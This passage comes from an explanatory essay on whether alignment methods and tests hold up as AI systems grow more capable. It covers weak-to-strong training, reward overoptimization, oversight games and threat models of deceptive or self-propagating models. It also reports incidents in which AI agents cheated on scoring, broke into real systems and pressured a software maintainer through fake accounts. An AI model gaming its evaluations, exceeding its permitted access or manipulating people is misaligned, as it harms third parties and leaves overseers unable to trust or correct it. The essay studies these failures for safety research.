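3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best performance it can reach. This is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

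PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 90%. A student that gets 81% right has a PGR of 21/30, or 0.7. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0. The measure becomes erratic when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. With a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, one percentage point of noise in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

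A student can beat its supervisor because pretraining has already taught it a lot about the task. The labels only have to show it which task to do, and they can do that even with many mistakes. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining computation differed by up to a factor of ten million, and students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap under a supervisor roughly as good as GPT-2. Larger students recovered more of the gap on these questions, but less on chess puzzles. Developers who train on human ratings also need to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. On that task, students recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

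The team then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. The term made smaller students slightly worse on the language tasks, but it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Researchers who tried the term only on small students would have dropped it, as they would have dropped step-by-step reasoning. The GPT-4 result is also a fair test of transfer, because Burns and colleagues set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while they developed their methods.

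They also tested a small version of the plan in which each generation of AI aligns the next. A small model labelled training data for a slightly larger one, which did the same for a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This helped on chess, where models learned well from a weaker model's labels only when the two were close in size. It helped little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

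Burns and colleagues described two ways in which their students may have had an easier task than a superhuman model would:

- **Imitation.** The students were not good at copying a smaller model's mistakes, and the largest copied them least. A future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think. Trained on human labels, it might learn to give the answer a person would give, including when the person is wrong.
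- **Knowledge already in the data.** People had written about most of these tasks, so the students had seen human-level answers in pretraining. Nobody has written down superhuman answers, and a model's superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. In one check on this point, an old image classifier supervised a newer vision model that had never seen a label, and the student still did much better than its supervisor.

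More training does not remove the first difficulty. With unlimited examples, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy its supervisor exactly and have a PGR of zero. On the preference task, students much stronger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical analysis, likewise traces the main limits to the weak model's quality and to excessive training on its labels. Researchers need the correct answers both to identify the best time to stop training and to calculate PGR, so they can do neither on questions that no human can answer.

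### A method that did not reach production

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported a far higher PGR on the preference task. They used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Qwen model with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as automated researchers, reached 0.97 after another five days.

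The second figure probably somewhat overstates how well the copies did. The copies could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data became part of their search. Some trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Some also worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the team disqualified the cheating it found.

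The team therefore tried two of the best methods on tasks not used in the search, retuning only the hyperparameters. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own judgement before any training, which was much poorer on code than on mathematics.

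The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of human preferences. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the most effective one, but according to the full report, the researchers tested a different method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models.

This method corrects the supervisor's labels before training on them. It asks the untrained strong model which of two answers is better, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. For illustration, suppose the supervisor prefers answer A and is right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives B a 90% chance of being better, the combined probability of A is

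(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.21

so the method changes the label to B. If the strong model gives B only a 52% chance, the same calculation gives A a probability of 0.68 and the label stays as it was. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too faint to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked in the wrong way, since they made the model answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

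That explanation is plausible but untested. The failure does show what the method needs to work, and researchers could check a new model for that before relying on the method. But one attempt with one method is much weaker evidence of how often methods carry over.

### Ten fixes that held on larger models

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner at Anthropic reported better results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and inventing facts. Each method was given about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The methods could not train on a stronger model's answers, so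 any improvement had to come from the method itself.

Each behaviour was measured on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, a method was given the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, and its score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%. The score is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so a method had to improve behaviour on all of them to do well. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

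For each of the ten behaviours, the team chose one of the leading methods and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. All ten behaviours still improved on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. This test is slightly generous, because the team had used the same benchmark to choose among the leading methods. The larger models were also tested with Petri, which had played no part in that choice. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation. The larger models behaved at least as well with the chosen methods as without them.

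The study's best-known result concerns a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on its best dataset, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score under Petri. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of data on the Opus checkpoint itself and kept the best, rather than carrying over a finished method from a weak model. The experiment therefore shows the research loop working on a stronger model than the one running it. The difference in capability was small. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The checkpoint had also already received some initial training on alignment-related data.

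Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and that they did not test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers now use a great deal of such training to make models good at programming and long projects. If it rewards cutting corners, it could undo an earlier fix. The order of training therefore matters, but the researchers measured the models' behavior only immediately after the fix.

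The checks for side effects were also loose. A method passed unless it clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, and the tests had so few questions that a drop of about 11 points could pass. All ten methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. When the team ran the search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the top method scored 48 points but made the model refuse too many harmless requests, and the best method that passed every check scored 22.

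### Why did one transfer and not the other?

The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the breadth of the search is the explanation with the most direct evidence. In April, the automated researchers improved their methods on a single kind of data, whereas in August each method had to improve several benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues tested whether this mattered by running a search on one benchmark for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document take over a model. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0% on another, and it made the model worse on a third. Three other teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, found methods with almost no average effect on benchmarks the teams had not seen.

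That evidence is about whether a method transfers between tests, and a method could pass every test at one model size and still fail at a larger one. The April method also needed a strong model that made clear judgments about the particular comparisons in the data, which most of the August methods did not need. About three-quarters of the August methods had the model generate some of its own training examples, which programs then filtered or labelled by simple rules. This approach can produce new data suited to whichever model it is applied to.

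The August test was also easier in other respects. Its largest step was to a model 4.7 times the size, and the comparison was with a model that had not received the fix. The April move from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to Claude Sonnet 4 changed the model family, data and training system at once. Ten successes on the smaller step and one failure on the larger could mean that methods gradually lose their effect as the gap between models grows, or equally that the April prompt was poorly chosen. Trying the best April method on models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters would help distinguish these explanations.

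Work on other kinds of training gives some reason to expect that alignment methods will carry over to stronger models, and some reason to doubt it. *CritICL* (2026) found that small models' reasoning mistakes often recur in larger ones, and suggests that this is partly because models of one family share their architecture and training. A fix for a shared weakness has a good chance of working on both. But *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) gave four Qwen models, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, identical training on worked mathematical solutions. The largest, only about eight times the size of the smallest, improved across many subjects, while the smaller ones tended to copy the style of the solutions.

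### When more training makes a model worse

Methods that scored higher in the August study did not always produce better behaviour. On deception, the median method lowered the Petri score from 7.5 to 5.4, where lower is safer, while the method at the top of the leaderboard scored 5.7. That difference is within the noise, so the top method's higher leaderboard score seems to have brought no reduction in deception that Petri could measure.

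In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a more severe version of this problem. To train a chatbot on human feedback, developers usually fit a reward model to people's ratings, then train the chatbot to score well with it. The reward model is an imperfect proxy for the people. Since human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of humans to supply the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on its scores, then optimised language models against the small ones.

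The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's answers have moved from where they started. When the model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the harm builds up. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and by d = 5 the model is no better than before optimisation. A larger reward model has a smaller β, so developers can optimise against it for longer.

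Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. This was a real forecast, but its range was narrower than it appears because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Sixty times as many answers raised d, the square root of the divergence, from about 2.4 to about 3.2.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, the reward model might have learned that longer answers are better, which is true only up to a point. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real, and quality would never go down.

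For stronger systems, the key question is whether a more capable model exploits the same proxy more. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from the training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is mildly reassuring, but two sizes cannot establish a trend. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites work by Pan and others in which the gap grew as the optimising system became more capable.

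The rise and fall occurs with more than one technique. Some newer methods train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods well too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model during the run should delay the fall, but later work by Wolf and others found that over-optimisation persists even with this retraining.

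The curve is not inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that rates every answer two points too high still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-rated answer does no harm. The harm depends on which answers a proxy overrates and whether optimisation leads the model towards them. The formulas are also incomplete. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

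Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws could break down for a more capable model, which might deliberately manipulate whatever is scoring it. The models in their experiments exploited mistakes in the proxy without understanding that there was a proxy. The experiments also leave out any difference between the ratings people give and what people really want, since the gold reward model was correct by definition.

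### Oversight across a capability gap

Wentworth's worry about hidden problems applies to overseers as well as reward models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chance of success changes when the system it watches is more capable. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard should win with probability

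1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the model plays perfectly. Tests on a simple counting game roughly fitted this pattern.

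The four oversight games turned out quite differently. The last column gives the estimated chance of success when the system to be overseen is 400 points above the original Guard in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard must do | Effect of greater general ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Helps the Guard but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Helps the Guard more | 13.5% |
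| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | Helps the Houdini more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Helps the Guard but hardly the Houdini | 9.4% |

A judge could be right half of the time by tossing a coin, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks. Wargames shows that an overseer can gain more from greater ability and still usually lose if the game favours the other side from the start.

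These estimates already assume what Engels and colleagues call nested oversight, in which each generation of models oversees the next, with the best number of steps. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the Guard, but every step has to succeed. Suppose both roles improve at the same rate and a Guard has a 300-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. Across a 400-point gap, a single step succeeds 36% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 64% of the time, and both succeed 41% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, but all four succeed only 33% of the time. If the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, extra steps do not help.

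The percentages are not reliable forecasts of real oversight. Engels and colleagues never ran the nested version; they calculated its results from the fitted lines, assuming that the steps were independent. Their Houdinis were ordinary models told to deceive, and in Backdoor Code the more capable ones won more often only because more of their programs worked, not because they hid their faults better. A system that had learned to deceive through training might improve differently as it became more capable.

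### Extending the results to stronger systems

Experiments of this kind are most informative when a method fails. If a method fails on a slightly stronger model, researchers have good reason not to trust it on a much stronger one without changes. Success at several model sizes is better evidence than a single success, especially if researchers also know why the method works. For example, Burns and colleagues showed that the confidence term made students copy fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, and researchers could look for the same effect in a new model.

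Researchers can't use a trend across model sizes to predict the effect of a condition that was absent at every size tested. None of the students in these experiments could gain anything by misleading its supervisor, and the researchers always had correct answers, or a judge they treated as correct, to check the results against. Burns and colleagues accept that good benchmark results will not be enough for systems whose failures would be very harmful, and say that researchers must also understand when and why their methods work.

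Researchers can add some of the missing conditions now. Burns and colleagues suggest having schoolchildren supervise the strongest models, which would replace a small model's mistakes with human ones. Developers could put the August fixes through months of further reinforcement learning and test them again. Engels and colleagues would like to train models to act against their overseers instead of just telling them to. Each change would make the weak system a better stand-in for the strong one. But a model trained to deceive may still deceive differently from one that learned to do so unnoticed.

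Wen and colleagues warn that methods found on small models may also do worse than methods found directly on large ones. In their study, reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough to benefit. Developers can respond by repeating the search on each new model, as Sonnet 5 did with the Opus checkpoint. That search took more than 50 attempts, on a model that could safely be trained badly and then retrained.

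## Have alignment methods and tests held up across successive frontier models?

Developers already repeat the search for alignment methods on every new model, because they have products to release. The results form a long record of whether alignment work keeps up with capability, but the record is hard to interpret because a developer may change the size, the data, the amount of reinforcement learning, the alignment training and the tests between one model and the next. If bad behaviour becomes rarer, the developer's overall approach has kept up so far, but this doesn't establish whether any single method would work unchanged on a stronger model.

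### Better scores in 2025

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He had been nervous early in 2025 because the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved badly: Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record levels of deception. Some theories of misalignment predicted that more reinforcement learning would produce models that pursue their own goals and learn to hide them.

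Leike's evidence that developers can manage the problem comes mainly from automated auditing, the approach behind Petri. His team gives the auditing model a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a shutdown that the model under test can prevent only by harming people.

On this measure, Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than Opus 4 (May), and Opus 4.5 (November) was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and GPT-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.5.

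Simple remedies worked well against failures such as agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own harms people to reach a goal or avoid being shut down, as in the blackmail test. To reduce it, Leike's team made some example data for fine-tuning, some reinforcement learning prompts and some artificial data for the reward model. The rate of agentic misalignment fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

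The blackmail test was highly contrived. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* (2025) recounts that the researchers set out to produce blackmail and closed off the model's other options one by one. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, criticised many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. If failing such a test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous in ordinary use, passing it is also weak evidence that the model is safe, especially after the developer has trained against that kind of failure.

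Leike calls automated auditing very imperfect but the best measure available. His team also uses it to choose remedies, so scores could improve faster than behaviour, as they did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models. However, fixed tests and users' impressions pointed the same way as the audit scores. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also reported no confirmed cases of research sabotage in the four frontier models it tested.

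Leike's main reservation is that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode". People can read and understand what current models produce, and his team depends on this to make training data, review transcripts and judge progress. He expects that many current approaches won't work the same way once people can't follow a model's actions. His team also spent a good part of 2025 working on how to supervise hard tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress.

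### Has anyone met the hard part yet?

Evan Hubinger leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and was first author of the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he too describes most present models as pretty well aligned, but he remains very worried about later ones.

Hubinger discusses the difficulty of alignment using a scale from his colleague Chris Olah, which includes the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. If developers only have to find visible faults and train them away, alignment is about as hard as building the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. He argues that the evidence so far does not rule out that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme.

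One hard part of alignment is overseeing a system smarter than its overseers, which developers have not yet had to do. Another is ensuring that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. Developers have faced this second problem in an easy form, because the misaligned models they caught wrote down their bad reasons, misbehaved openly and treated staged scenarios as real.

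Early in 2024 Hubinger put probabilities on three ways in which training could produce catastrophic misalignment:

- **Pretraining alone**, 5–10%. He has since lowered this to 1–5%, because larger pretrained models have continued to act as predictors of text and have not become agents with their own goals.
- **Bad characters**, 10–15%. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and reinforcement learning may accidentally select a misaligned one. Most of the misalignment seen so far is of this kind.
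- **Long-term goals**, 20–25%. Someone who trains an AI to run a company rewards it for gathering money and influence. Enough training of this kind could produce an agent with lasting goals, which would have a reason to behave well until its release.

He considers the third the most concerning, and developers have hardly encountered it, because they have done little training on long-term goals in the real world.

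He also expects bad characters to become harder to spot as models grow stronger. A weak model is poor at imitating a superintelligence, so training favours characters it can play well, such as the AIs of fiction. He thinks the melodramatic blackmail seen in tests comes from such characters. A stronger model might do better in training by acting as it predicts a real superintelligence would, and a misaligned character of that sort could hide its aims more skilfully.

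Leike's evidence might barely change Hubinger's mind, as a small calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and expects success with models like today's 95% of the time if it is easy and 80% of the time if it is hard. Seeing that success should raise their probability that alignment is easy from 50% to only 54%. The update is small because success with models that people can still understand is almost as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. Someone who expected present models to go badly wrong should update much more.

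According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, partly because current models are better aligned than he had expected. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough.

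In a reply to Hubinger, Garriga-Alonso argued that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. He does not expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models need enormous investment, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. He also expects misaligned characters to stay recognisable, because they come from human text, none of which was written by a superintelligence.

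Hubinger agrees that a single new model probably couldn't take over directly. He worries more that developers will use a misaligned model to help design its successor, and that the model will align the successor to itself. The first model would not have to do anything conspicuous, and people might see no failure until a much stronger model was in use. This is a serious answer to the claim that people can fail repeatedly, but it requires a model that can sabotage research undetected by the people and programs checking it.

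### Failures outside the test

In the summer of 2026, developers had several serious failures to learn from. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional target. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

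In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and fifteen systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name almost matched that of its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system but stopped after identifying the system as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into real systems, after trying and failing to abandon a task that had become impossible.

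Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had trusted these statements too much. Its fuller investigation found two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

Researchers examined this by restarting the models partway through the original transcripts and changing the evidence the models saw. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of these reruns. Adding a record showing the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a firmer instruction reduced it to zero. Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change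 its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents and tested eight models on them. In one test, a model could complete a cybersecurity task only by going outside the permitted area, and researchers counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action. The other test covered ordinary programming and data work that a model could finish only by crossing the boundary of its test environment. The most recent models are at the bottom of the table.

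| Model | Severely harmful action in the cybersecurity task | Attempt to cross the boundary in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two columns show different trends. Attempts to cross boundaries in ordinary work mostly became rarer, apart from a rise with Mythos 5. Severely harmful actions in the cybersecurity task peaked with Mythos 5, and the two newest models still took them more often than Opus 4.6 or 4.7 did. Anthropic warns against reading much into small differences, because the auditing model tries to provoke bad behaviour and adapts to the model under test.

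One comparison within the investigation avoids most of the problems of comparing model generations. Anthropic had built training tasks with a legitimate obstacle, which rewarded the model only for accepting that it could not finish. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and another without them. Anthropic released the version trained without them, which employees found more usable and which had only slightly worse alignment scores. Researchers later continued training from a midway checkpoint with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the new version about 2.8.

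This supports Leike's view that fairly simple training can correct a known fault, even in a very capable model. It also shows how a developer can miss the fault. The drop in alignment scores was within the normal variation between runs, and Anthropic's audits before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs about whether it was real.

Garriga-Alonso could fairly count the incidents as failures that people survived and learned from. Anthropic calls them valuable warning shots and has added the scenarios to its standard tests. But the Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after other incidents prompted a search.

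In 9 of 43 runs of an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI knows of no resulting harm. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in all, by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had not told the models to avoid manipulating people. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for "models with alignment training".

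AISI's researchers then replayed the scenario. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 stood out.

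When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, three other models began the attack in 0–13% of runs, compared with 83% for Mythos 5, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. A replay that starts partway through another model's work is an imperfect guide to what a model would do from the beginning, because the model might never have reached that point.

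### Low risk because of limited capability

Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low in February 2026 to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the August assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal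 version of the report.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had already based its confidence in the safety of Opus 4 and 4.1 partly on their limited capabilities. This reason weakens as models become more capable. If alignment methods are to carry over to systems capable of causing a catastrophe, the case for safety will eventually have to rest on the methods themselves.

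More capable models can also do more damage when they fail. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic described Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, as potentially its best aligned so far and also the one whose alignment failures were most dangerous. People give a more capable model harder work and supervise it less. If serious failures become half as common but each does three times as much harm, the expected harm rises by 50%.

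The kind of failure may change too. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates errors that a model makes consistently from errors that vary between attempts at the same task. The study calls the share of error due to variation incoherence:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but larger models were more incoherent in several settings. These results suggest that future failures may often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a hidden goal. The 2026 incidents only partly match this description. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, but Mythos 5 repeated its attack too consistently in the replays to dismiss as a random slip.

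### Do the tests still measure the same thing?

A falling rate of bad behaviour in tests is good news only if models respond to being tested in the same way as before. Leike thinks evaluation awareness played a fairly small part in the progress of 2025. His team examined activity inside Opus 4.5 and removed a set of training data that had made it much more likely to recognise tests. The resulting model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. If the model had been behaving well mainly because it recognised the tests, we would expect lower awareness to reveal more misbehaviour. Leike says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

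Later evidence is more worrying, though models' awareness of being tested doesn't rise steadily with capability. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI found that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested. But in Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity task, the two newest models concluded less often than Mythos 5 that their surroundings were simulated. Training and the realism of the test evidently matter too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

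This uncertainty affects how to interpret AISI's replay. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The rate of bad behaviour in a test is

observed rate = s × b₁ + (1 − s) × b₂

where s is the share of runs in which the model thinks it is being tested, b₁ is how often it misbehaves in those runs, and b₂ is how often it misbehaves when it thinks the situation is real. Suppose b₁ is 2% and b₂ is 20%. If s rises from 20% to 90%, the observed rate falls from 16.4% to 3.8%, although the model would behave no better in real use.

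Awareness can also make a model look worse. In Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity task, models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they believed the situation was fake in some way. If b₁ is 80% and b₂ is 5%, the same rise in s increases the observed rate from 20% to 72.5%. Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers against dismissing the bad behaviour as harmless play, because the models often gave invalid reasons for thinking that their targets were simulated. A model that excuses harm in this way may do the same when its targets are real.

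Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to do whatever will score well. Such a model would do well on any test it recognised, regardless of what its users wanted. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking learned in flawed training tasks is the main reason some of its models try to cross boundaries more often than others, though it has not confirmed this.

Reinforcement learning does not make every fault worse. Opus 5's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.4 to 1.7 during training. The results depend greatly on what the training rewards. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in ways that encouraged reward hacking. In a simulation based on another real incident, this version carried out an attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did so.

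Researchers have also used models' written reasoning to check why they behave well, but AISI reported in December 2026 that this reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence about frontier models. Hubinger expects developers will eventually have to train a model without being able to tell reliably from its behaviour whether the training worked. He thinks the best evidence would then come from first testing the training process on models with deliberately built-in faults, where researchers know what to look for, and from a better science of how training generalises.

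## Could a scientific theory of deep learning justify extrapolation?

Developers who extend a scaling law to a larger model are relying on a fitted trend, and they cannot tell from the fit alone where the trend will stop. Similarly, someone who has hung only light weights on a spring can fit a straight line to how far it stretches, but cannot tell from that line how much weight would stretch it permanently. An engineer who understands the metal can estimate that weight beforehand. With a theory of how neural networks learn, researchers might likewise be able to predict which results from weak AI systems will hold for stronger ones.

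### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is beginning to emerge. They call it learning mechanics, because a network's parameters move under the pull of the loss rather as an object moves under a force. The theory would describe training, the network's internal features and its final performance, mostly through averages over many parameters and examples. They offer five lines of evidence:

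- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks become easier to describe as their size approaches infinity.
- A few overall quantities obey simple laws, such as scaling laws.
- Researchers can work out what individual hyperparameters do. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step), for instance, while halving the number of steps, leaves simple gradient descent on nearly the same course.
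- Networks with different designs and tasks show many of the same phenomena, including similar internal features.

Simon and colleagues want the theory to be "humble", meaning explicit about what it cannot describe. Physics students learn when a law fails along with the law itself. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to fail mainly for small or specially constructed networks. If they are right, extrapolation would be easier to justify, because larger models would be the easier case for the theory.

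Some of the five lines help more with extrapolation than others. An unexplained law is still a fitted trend, however well it fits. Solved models and limits are more useful because they show what a trend depends on.

### A network that theorists can solve

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without its nonlinear operations, so it only multiplies its input by one matrix after another. It can't learn language or recognise a cat, but its training is still complicated, because the parameters multiply one another.

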